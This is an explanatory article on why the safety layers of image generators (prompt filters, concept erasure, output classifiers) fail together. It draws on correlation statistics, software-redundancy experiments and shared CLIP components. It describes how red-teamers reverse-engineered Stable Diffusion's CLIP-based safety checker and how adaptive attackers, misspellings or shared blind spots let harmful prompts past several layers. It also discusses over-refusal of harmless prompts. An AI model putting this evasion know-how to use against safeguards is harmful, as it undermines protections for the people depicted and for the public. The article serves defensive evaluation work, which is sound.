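# Correlated failures across the safety layers of image generators

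## The safety layers of an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most people use one through a commercial product such as ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's own services produce 4 billion images a week. Some users ask for pictures that the product's content policy forbids, for instance sexual images of real people or extremist propaganda. A violative image is one that a grader (a person or another AI model) judges to break the policy.

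To prevent harmful pictures, developers check the prompt, change the image model itself, and check the finished picture. Each defence that can stop or alter a harmful request or image is a layer, and a product's layers together form its stack. Using several layers is called defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes its purpose as limiting "the impact of individual safeguard failures". Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* uses a common illustration, a row of slices of Swiss cheese in which every slice has holes but the next slice covers them. This works only to the extent that the holes are in different places. If the requests that get past the prompt check mostly produce images that also get past the image check, the second check adds much less than its own test results suggest. Finding out how far the layers of image generators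 miss different things takes evidence and some knowledge of what each layer does.

### How the model makes a picture

Suppose a user types "a fox asleep under a hedge, in watercolour". Stable Diffusion, the open model on which researchers have done most of their work on attacks and defences, handles this in three stages, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out in detail. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents a text or an image. The encoder in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, trained together, that place texts and images in one space of embeddings, so that a picture of a fox lies near the words for it. (CLIP also turns up in some of the safety layers.)

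Next, a denoising network starts from pure random noise and removes it step by step. It works on a compressed version of the picture rather than on pixels. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program combines the two estimates:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · [ε(c) − ε(∅)], with α > 1

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. Multiplying it by α exaggerates that difference, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. After the last step, a decoder converts the result into pixels. No step in this procedure checks whether the picture is permissible.

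Some newer generators work differently from plain diffusion models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator built into the GPT-4o chat model as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. The generator's successor has a "thinking" mode that reasons about the prompt and can search the web before generating an image, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The chat model in front of such a generator can decline a request in words or rewrite it, neither of which a plain diffusion model can do.

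### The path of one request

If the user types the fox prompt into ChatGPT, the product can stop it at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes them in order (a system card is a developer's account of a product's risks and safeguards). First, a language model compares the request with the content policy and can refuse it before the image model receives anything. Then a monitor, a separate model trained on the policy, checks all the text and any uploaded pictures sent to the image tool, and can block generation. Next, the image model may draw what the user asked for or, if its training leads it to, something milder. Finally, the monitor checks the finished picture and either blocks it or lets the product display it.

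The older stack described in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) had more separate parts: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that scan the conversation, word blocklists, automatic rewriting of the prompt, and classifiers for the finished image. The rewriting would have expanded the fox prompt into a fuller description. In other cases it removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms, so it could make a request harmless without refusing it.

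Google's arrangement is similar. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation distinguishes refusals by the model, which usually arrive as text replies, from blocked prompts and blocked images. Its list of filter codes also shows that the prompt and image filters cover different categories. Both check for sexual content, violence and hate. Only the prompt filters check for dangerous content, personal information, and toxic or vulgar language, and only the image filters check for faces, where a customer has disallowed them. Some categories therefore have no dedicated second layer, though broader categories such as "prohibited content" apply to both prompts and images and may still stop the request.

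### What each layer has to go on

A prompt filter checks the user's text before the product makes an image. It can be a word list, a trained classifier or a language model. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, tested a range of filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 harmful ones, 2,000 of them from a collection of attacks.

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts refused |
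|---|---|---|
| Word list | 84.4% | 1.6% |
| Trained classifier (NSFW-Text-Classifier) | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples | 23.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 9.2% | 54.8% |

Llama-Guard-3, a language model for moderating text, flagged nothing. These filters check only the prompt, which is an imperfect guide to the picture. While building DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that prompts its text filter marked as unsafe could still yield safe images. It also found that innocuous wording could describe a forbidden picture, and took this weakness of input classifiers as evidence of "the need for a multi-layer mitigation system".

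The text encoder does not refuse requests. It can stop a harmful one only by converting it into numbers that lead to a harmless picture, either because it never learned the wording or because a developer has retrained it to do so. Its input is the prompt alone, without the policy or the finished picture. It also processes text differently from a human reader. Zhang and colleagues report that a typing error or a few stray characters can change the content of the picture considerably. A filter may therefore judge a sentence on a different meaning from the one that steers the image.

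A developer can also change what the model itself can draw or tends to draw. Concept erasure changes an image model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its generation process so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Some methods do this by altering the noise formula above. Developers can also remove explicit pictures from the training data. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3 but relaxed its broadest filters because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against drawing them. A third option is safety training. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn harmful requests into acceptable ones, and this mode produced images that violated policy less often than the standard mode.

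A safety layer inside a diffusion model works on the embedding and the partly generated image. It has no access to the user's purpose and covers only the concepts the developer chose. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of refusals by image generators, leaves out such methods because each tends to address an isolated problem. Zhang and colleagues add that these defences work better against prompts that name the forbidden content than against prompts that avoid naming it.

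An output classifier checks the finished image and blocks it if it breaks policy. It is the only layer that examines what the user would receive, so it can catch a bad image generated from an innocent prompt, which early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced. It can also miss visible violations. OpenAI tested its classifier for sexual imagery on 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive region, and the first version found 1 of them. After the company cleaned the training data, added composite pictures with a small offensive patch, and had the classifier examine three overlapping crops of each image, the classifier found 50.

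Other harms are not visible in the image. A picture of an unremarkable man may violate his privacy, but only the prompt reveals who he is. Cheng and colleagues measured refusal rates that are consistent with this. FLUX1.1-Pro, which they say relies on an image checker, refused 97.0% of harmful prompts about violence but only 10.0% of those about private individuals. DALL·E 3, accessed through OpenAI's API, refused 55.0% of the prompts about private individuals, which they attribute to its language-model text filter. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the refusals because they could not observe the filters. The best reason to expect prompt filters and output classifiers to miss different harms is that they start from different information.

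### Hosted products and open-weight models

All of this assumes that the safety layers are in place. In a hosted product, the model runs on the company's computers, so users can't remove a filter. Business customers get some control. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes how users of its Imagen models can choose a filtering level and turn off the generation of people or faces.

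Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The prompt filter and the output classifier are separate programs, so the user can leave them out. Black Forest Labs (2025) offers FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter model, through several hosting companies and as a download in a version that runs on a gaming graphics card. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had no refusals of its own in tests by Cheng and colleagues, so they switched on an add-on image checker. The checker compares the picture's CLIP embedding with those of a short list of unsafe concepts, mostly sexual ones, and it blocked 3.0% of the harmful prompts. For a smaller FLUX.2 model, NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* leaves users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls.

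A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards its developer built into the weights. According to the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs reduced risks in the weights as well as in its hosted services. But other people can retrain an open-weight model to get around its built-in safeguards, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out. Correlation between layers therefore matters most for hosted products. It hardly matters when a determined user runs an open-weight model, because there may be no second layer left.

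The safety layers around a model, or their settings, may depend on how users access it. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts in *OVERT* through the API and 51.7% through ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT uses the same filters with stricter settings.

### Misses and false refusals

Jin and colleagues write the pipeline as a triplet (C_p, D, C_i): a prompt checker, an image model and an image checker. Each checker returns 1 for "allow" and 0 for "block". For a prompt *p*, the user gets a picture only if

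C_p(p) = 1 and C_i(D(p)) = 1.

A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and a layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The whole stack fails when both checkers return 1 and a grader still finds the picture harmful. How often that happens depends on each layer's miss rate and on whether the layers miss the same cases.

Measuring whether filters fail together depends on accurate labels. When human annotators rechecked I2P, a widely used set of supposedly harmful prompts, Jin and colleagues found that 36.3% of the prompts were safe or unrelated to image safety. A filter that correctly allows one of these prompts is counted as missing a harmful one, so two good filters that both allow it appear to fail together.

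Test results also depend on whether the people writing the prompts adapt them to the defences. A fixed test set consists of harmful prompts written in advance and not adjusted to the defences. One example is the harmful half of *OVERT*, which has 1,785 plainly worded prompts. OpenAI also notes that its results for Images 2.5 apply to "a fixed adversarial test set". An adaptive adversary revises inputs in response to what the defences block. The difference can be large. The *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses AI models in general and not image generators, finds that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. Layers that miss different prompts on a fixed test set may still share a weakness that only an adaptive adversary would find, so fixed test sets cannot establish how well a stack withstands such an adversary.

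Developers could respond by adding more layers, but each layer can also block harmless requests, an error called a false refusal. A harmless request has to pass every layer, so a stack refuses at least as many of them as its strictest layer would alone. Cheng and colleagues tested image generators with harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a Minecraft tutorial about fireworks. False refusals ran from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, and the systems that were safer on harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical order). These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the testers kept prompts that another model had tended to refuse. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused a larger share of the harmless prompts (74.0%) than of their harmful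 counterparts (67.0%).

OpenAI has published a direct measurement of how adding a layer affects safety and false refusals. On conversations from its external red team (testers recruited to attack the product), GPT-4o's image generator with prompt and output blocking scored 95.5% for avoiding unsafe output and 94.1% for avoiding false refusals. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the safety score to 97.1% but lowered the score for avoiding false refusals to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the safety score rose by only 0.3 percentage points and the score for avoiding false refusals fell by 0.3 points. At 4 billion images a week, one additional false refusal per thousand images would come to about 4 million a week.

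## How joint failure is defined and calculated

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every safety layer lets through. If the layers fail independently, it equals the product of their individual miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much defence in depth depends on correlation, using the example of ten layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases. Together, the layers would miss one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed exactly the same cases. Separate tests of each layer would give the same results in both situations, so they can't be used to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

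### Two layers

Score a layer 1 if it misses a harmful case and 0 if it blocks it. Phi (φ) is the correlation between two layers' scores, with 0 meaning no association. To calculate it, take the joint miss rate, subtract the product of the two miss rates p₁ and p₂, and divide by the standard deviations of the two scores, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

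This is an identity, so it holds for any two layers that judge the same cases, however they work. Suppose each layer misses 10%. The product is 1% and the square root is 9%. At φ = 0 the joint miss rate is 1%, and at φ = 0.4 it is 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.6%. For 1,000 harmful cases, the possibilities look like this:

| φ | Both layers miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Both block |
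|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 846 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

At φ = 0.4, a second layer still reduces the number of harmful cases that get through from 100 to 46. But it stops only 54 of the 100 cases that get past the first layer, while a developer would expect it to stop 90 based on its own 10% miss rate.

The top and bottom rows show the limits on the joint miss rate at these individual miss rates. In general, the joint miss rate cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), because the joint misses are a subset of each layer's misses. It also cannot fall below max(0, p₁+p₂−1). If two layers each miss 60% of cases, their misses must overlap on at least 20% of cases, because the two rates add up to 120%.

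These limits also restrict φ. A value of 1 would require the two layers to miss exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one of them misses more than the other. The highest possible value occurs when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, that value is

φ_max = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

Among the prompt filters that Jin and colleagues tested, GPT-4o without examples missed 9.2% of harmful prompts and the word list missed 84.4%. With these miss rates, φ can be at most 0.14. At that value, the word list would catch none of the prompts that GPT-4o missed, even though 0.14 looks close to independence. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, therefore reports φ both as a raw value and as a fraction of its maximum.

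A product's ordinary logs are not enough to measure φ, because a later layer never receives what an earlier layer has blocked. A tester has to switch off the blocking and record both layers' verdicts on every case. For a prompt filter and an output classifier, this means generating pictures from prompts that the filter would have stopped and having a grader decide which pictures are violative. If a harmful prompt produces a harmless picture, the output classifier is right not to flag it, and counting that as a miss would distort the result.

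### Shared difficulty

Two layers can fail together even if they have no component in common and neither influences the other. It is enough that some harmful cases are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 90% of harmful inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that each of two layers misses 2% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Suppose also that within each group the layers miss independently. Each layer then misses

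0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

of all inputs. Independence would predict a joint miss rate of 7.8% × 7.8%, or 0.6%. The true figure is

0.9 × (2%)² + 0.1 × (60%)² = 3.6%,

six times as high. The reason is that a miss by the first layer is evidence that the input is hard. Only 10% of the inputs are hard, but 77% of those that get past the first layer are. The second layer therefore faces a much worse selection than it did in its own test, and misses 47% of it. In terms of the identity above, φ is 0.42.

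Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this. They were studying a technique in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Their model assigns each input *x* a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of a population of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come at random from this population, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

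probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. Variance is never negative, so joint failures in this model are at least as common as under independence, and equally common only if every input is equally difficult. In the example above, the variance of the difficulty is 3.0 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 0.6% and 3.6%.

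The gap grows in relative terms as a developer adds layers. A third layer with the same pattern of difficulty would lower the joint miss rate from 3.6% to 2.2%, whereas independence would predict 0.05%. The gap can also be very large when individual failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented case in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, more than a hundred times the rate that independence predicts.

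Eckhardt and Lee's result is about programs that people write to one specification by similar methods. A company that puts a prompt filter in front of an output classifier has chosen two quite different tools, and an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this situation. Each method of development has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

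probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance can be negative. Suppose the two layers still miss 2% of their easy inputs and 60% of their hard ones, but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for each. Each layer still misses 7.8% overall, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.27%, less than half of what independence predicts. In theory, deliberate diversity can therefore do better than independence. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system in advance. They mention one experiment with a negative correlation and call it rather contrived. They advise measuring the dependence rather than inferring it from how different the designs look.

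Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same formula to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. They recommend what they call tailored diversity, which means making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. To do this, a developer needs each layer's miss rate for each type of attack, because an overall average hides each layer's weaknesses. These rates also put an upper limit on joint failure without assuming that the layers fail independently. For each type of attack, the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of the two layers' miss rates, and averaging these limits, weighted by how common each type is, gives a limit on the overall joint miss rate. In the example where different inputs are hard for each layer, this limit is 2.0%, which is low enough to prove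 that the pair is much better than either layer alone. In the example where the same inputs are hard for both, the limit is 7.8%, which is too high to prove any improvement over a single layer.

The weakness of this method is its weighting, because attackers control the mix of attacks. In the earlier example, each layer misses 60% of the hard inputs, so an attacker who sends only hard inputs gets 36% of them past both. The misses are independent within that group, so φ is exactly 0 despite the high joint miss rate. The value of φ depends on the mix of cases as well as on the two layers, and a low value does not guarantee a low joint miss rate.

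### The Knight-Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students wrote 27 versions of one program, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers drew a different 200 for each version so that this screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

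They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

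Many of the joint failures involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain them. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Programmers made some of the same mistakes separately. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on every input that made the second fail. Counting only these failures,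 φ is 0.40, which is well below 1 but is the maximum for two failure rates this unequal.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the technique objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some critics of misdescribing the work. According to Littlewood and colleagues, later experiments had similar results.

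Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, three-version systems with a majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, though some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions. The experiment is therefore evidence against assuming that versions fail independently, but not against using several versions.

It is unclear how far this applies to image generators. The 27 programs performed the same task on the same data, whereas a prompt filter and an output classifier start from different information, which should make their failures less correlated. However, the experiment used random inputs, and nobody was searching for inputs that would defeat several programs at once.

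### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Few readers have a feel for what a φ of 0.4 costs, and φ applies only to pairs. Yang proposes a more intuitive measure, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The examples so far come out as follows:

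| Example | Joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers missing 10% each, φ = 0 | 1.0% | 2.00 |
| Two layers missing 10% each, φ = 0.4 | 4.6% | 1.34 |
| Two layers, same inputs hard for both | 3.6% | 1.30 |
| Three layers, same inputs hard for all | 2.2% | 1.50 |
| Two layers, different inputs hard for each | 0.27% | 2.32 |

A count above the actual number of layers, as in the last row, means that the layers fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Yang's own measurements include pairs of layers with a count of little more than one and pairs with a count of about two.

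The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest individual miss rate, so the count cannot fall below ln(min p) / ln(g). This floor equals 1 only when all the layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as their miss rates move apart. For the word list and GPT-4o it is 1.87, so a reported count of "1.87 layers" would seem to indicate near-independence even though the word list might be adding nothing. Yang therefore gives the floor next to every count, and sometimes rescales the count so that 0 stands for complete overlap and 1 for independence.

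The count doesn't measure how good the layers are, so two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful cases count as a full 2 while letting a quarter of the cases through. If a test finds no joint misses, it gives only a lower limit on the count, which depends on the size of the test. Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. Many sets of harmful prompts are smaller than that, including the one in *OVERT*, which has 1,785 prompts.

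### Three questions about joint failure

All of these formulas require a list of cases, and the choice of list changes what the result means. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three questions that people often confuse. The paper is about language models, but the questions apply equally to image generators.

| Question | How a tester would answer it |
|---|---|
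| Can people reach the same harmful aims past each layer? | Attack each layer separately, adapting the inputs to it, and compare which aims succeed |
| Do two layers miss the same input? | Give both layers identical inputs and compare their verdicts |
| What can an adaptive adversary get past the whole stack? | Attack the assembled product and count the violative images |

Two safety layers can be vulnerable to all the same aims without ever missing the same input. Suppose an attacker wants a recruitment poster for an extremist group. The attacker might find one prompt that the prompt filter allows, but the output classifier blocks the resulting picture. A different prompt might lead to a picture that the output classifier would allow, but the prompt filter blocks that prompt. Each layer has then failed for this aim, although the product stops both attempts.

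The reverse inference is also invalid. If a persistent attacker can get past each layer for every aim, outcomes do not vary between aims, so the correlation across aims is undefined, whether or not the layers miss the same individual inputs. The identity for the joint miss rate applies only when the layers receive the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their paper described defences as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different by construction.

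The rate at which two layers miss the same input doesn't show what an adaptive adversary could do to the whole stack. An average over a fixed test set gives little weight to rare inputs, which may be the only ones an attacker cares about. If each attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix, someone who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of success at a joint miss rate of 1%, and about a 38% chance at 4.6%. But an adaptive adversary does not draw at random. Yang, who tested without such an adversary, warns that a count near 2 offers no protection against an attack aimed at the inputs that both layers miss.

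Another difficulty is that one layer can change what later layers receive. The older DALL·E 3 stack rewrote prompts, so its output classifier judged an image made from the rewritten prompt, not the user's original. Testing the two layers separately would not show how the rewriting affected the stack. It could strengthen the stack by making a harmful request harmless, or weaken it by removing a phrase that would have produced a recognisably harmful image. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on language models, full stacks let more through than expected from measuring each layer separately, wherever the data could show a difference.

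Layering can also work in the defender's favour, because an attacker who has to get past every layer at once has fewer options than one who attacks the layers separately. There may be no input that gets past them all. With some methods of attack, changing an input to get past one layer makes it more conspicuous to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text which a language model rates as improbable. It blocked none of 100 harmful requests in plain wording, but blocked all 100 after one kind of attack had altered the text to overcome the model's own refusals. Against a second kind of attack with the same purpose, it again blocked none.

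Evading one safety layer of an image generator could similarly make the rest of the attack harder. Wording vague enough to get past a prompt filter may also be too vague for the image model to draw what the user wanted, or it may produce a picture so explicit that the output classifier blocks it. Whether this happens depends on how the layers respond to the same change. If a single change misleads both the prompt filter and the output classifier, getting past the second layer takes the attacker no extra effort.

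## Components that several layers share

A single change could mislead two layers if both depend on the same network. Published designs contain several examples of shared networks, because developers often build new filters on large pretrained models instead of training them from scratch. CLIP is the best-documented case.

### CLIP in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.x turns prompts into embeddings with the text half of a CLIP model called ViT-L/14, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the university research group that released the model. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the same CLIP model, made by OpenAI, as the parent of the image checker supplied with Stable Diffusion. The checker's card contains little other information, and its entries for training data, test data and results all read "More information needed".

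The generator uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the image toward the prompt, and the safety checker uses CLIP's image encoder to examine the result. The checker also depends indirectly on the text encoder, because it compares each image's embedding with stored embeddings that the text encoder produced from the names of unsafe concepts.

The developers did not document the checker's rule, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

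cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two are at right angles. The checker calculates the similarity between the picture's embedding x and each of 17 stored concept embeddings c₁ to c₁₇. It blocks the picture if

cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one concept i,

where tᵢ is a threshold set separately for each concept. Three more stored embeddings represent "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children. If a picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the other 17 thresholds. To take invented numbers, a picture with a similarity of 0.19 to a concept would pass a threshold of 0.20, but the checker would block it if a special-care match had lowered the threshold to 0.18. Boykis (2022), who also went through the code, points out that the filter's tuning is manual and rests on human judgement. A comment in the code warns that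 a stricter setting will block more harmless pictures.

The developers published the checker's 17 concepts only as embeddings, to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of them exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They later learned of a plain-text list in an online repository, which confirmed their results. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so the checker doesn't screen for violence. Adding it to a prompt filter therefore does little to stop violent images.

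That gap exists because Stable Diffusion's developers left violence off the list, not because of a limitation in CLIP. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) describes another image filter built on CLIP that has separate outputs for nudity, violence, and disturbing, hateful and political content, so the same network can evidently support a check for violence.

Other errors do seem to come from CLIP itself. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". They attribute this to CLIP placing pictures of Trump close to the concept of explicit material. The test was small, and it showed the checker blocking harmless pictures rather than missing explicit ones. Still,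 nobody deliberately built in this association, and any other layer that used the same embeddings could inherit it.

### How a shared encoder could cause joint misses

A developer who wants to forbid pictures of foxes might build two filters on CLIP. The output classifier compares each picture with the stored embedding of "fox", using the same method as Stable Diffusion's checker. The prompt filter compares the user's text with that embedding. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper on defences, describes prompt filters of this type, which discard a prompt if its embedding is too close to that of any prompt on an unsafe list.

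Suppose that CLIP places photographs of fox cubs closer to "puppy" than to "fox". CLIP is trained to place captions near their matching pictures, so the words "fox cub" probably lie near "puppy" as well. The same error in CLIP then causes the prompt filter to allow the words and the output classifier to allow the picture. Filters built on two unrelated networks would be less likely to share this mistake.

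Stable Diffusion's own use of CLIP is different, because the text encoder is not a filter. If the encoder fails to connect a word with foxes, the picture will not contain a fox and no harm results. For the stack to fail, the encoder has to carry the meaning well enough for the image model to draw the fox, and the image half of CLIP then has to place the finished picture too far from "fox". This can happen, partly because the generator works with more detail than the checker. The image model receives the text encoder's output for each fragment of the prompt, while the checker reduces the whole picture to one embedding. The common origin in CLIP is therefore a weaker link between these two parts than it would be between two CLIP-based filters. (Many concept-erasure methods also identify the concept to remove by its text embedding, so the same encoder can affect a third layer.)

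There is also an argument in favour of sharing. Das and colleagues chose CLIP for their own image filter partly because many image models use it, and it encodes information similar to theirs. A filter that knows fewer concepts than the generator will miss some of what the generator can draw. Their filter compares a picture with an unacceptable concept and an acceptable alternative, for example "R2D2" and "robot". If the two similarities are s_u and s_a, the probability it assigns to the unacceptable concept is

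exp(s_u/τ) / [exp(s_u/τ) + exp(s_a/τ)], with τ = 0.01

Similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 would give 88%, so a small difference is enough for a fairly confident decision. Das and colleagues then retrain the filter to push the embeddings of the two concepts further apart. Its weights then differ from those of the original CLIP model, and it may not share all of that model's blind spots.

In their tests, this filter was more effective and more robust than one earlier filter and seven methods that alter the image model. But they tested each defence separately, so the results do not show how much this filter's misses overlap with those of another layer.

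### Different readings of one prompt

Filters and text encoders can interpret the same prompt differently for several reasons.

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them into numbers, called embeddings, that reflect the captions it saw in training. "Fox" and "vixen" are likely to get similar embeddings because they accompany similar pictures. A word list matches both only if someone has entered both. A misspelling such as "watercolur" breaks into fragments that may still carry some of the original meaning, and two networks that split the word in different places may retain different amounts of it. When a word has two meanings, such as "crane," a filter might interpret it as the bird while the encoder leads the image model to draw the machine.

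Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained mainly on English captions, and CompVis reports in the model card that it performs significantly worse with prompts in other languages. It also has trouble with spatial arrangement. Given the card's example, "A red cube on top of a blue sphere", it may draw the right shapes and colours in the wrong places. A language model used as a prompt filter would easily interpret this prompt correctly, but its interpretation would not reliably predict the image.

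If a user asks for something forbidden, the outcome depends on what each part makes of the wording:

| | Encoder carries the forbidden meaning | Encoder loses the forbidden meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Filter recognises it | Filter blocks the prompt | Filter blocks a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture |
| Filter does not recognise it | Only later layers can stop the picture | User gets a harmless picture |

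*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026), a study of attacks, argues that prompt filters are weak partly because the filter and the generator process the same text with different aims, tokenizers and encoders.

Differences between two filters are useful because one may catch what the other misses, but differences between a prompt filter and the generator's text encoder are not. The filter has to predict what the encoder will convey, so any difference between them may cause misses. The best prompt filter would interpret text at least as well as the generator does, in the same languages and with the same vocabulary. The output classifier should be built on something other than the generator's text encoder.

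### Shared data, policies and monitors

Layers that share no weights can still share errors, for example because they were trained on the same data. CompVis trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on LAION-2B(en), a collection of web pictures with English captions. LAION, which built the collection, has also released a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. A developer who rebuilt the image checker on that model would remove the shared weights but introduce shared data. CompVis warns that the collection probably underrepresents communities that use other languages. An output classifier with the same gap might fail to recognise an offensive symbol from one of those communities. The gap does no harm if the generator cannot draw the symbol, but generators can often learn to draw a passable version of something from fewer examples than a moderator would want for training a reliable classifier.

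Several layers can also share a written policy. OpenAI applies one policy on biological risk, adapted for images, to all inputs and outputs of ChatGPT Images 2.5. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, a developer gives the image filter ShieldGemma 2 a picture and a written policy defining what is forbidden, and the model returns a probability that the picture violates the policy.

If the policy leaves out a type of harm, every layer that enforces it will let that harm through. Tests of the stack will probably not reveal this, because a grader who uses the same policy will not label the images as violations. The measured joint miss rate could be zero while the product reliably produces images its developer would have wanted to forbid. Ambiguous wording causes a milder version of the problem if the layers and the grader all apply it leniently.

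Giving each layer its own policy would not be an improvement, because a harm that appears in only one layer's policy is checked by only that layer, as with the categories that Google Cloud checks in prompts but not in images. A shared policy is also easier to repair. If a filter takes the policy as input, the developer can correct an omission by editing the text, but a classifier that learned the policy from labelled examples needs retraining.

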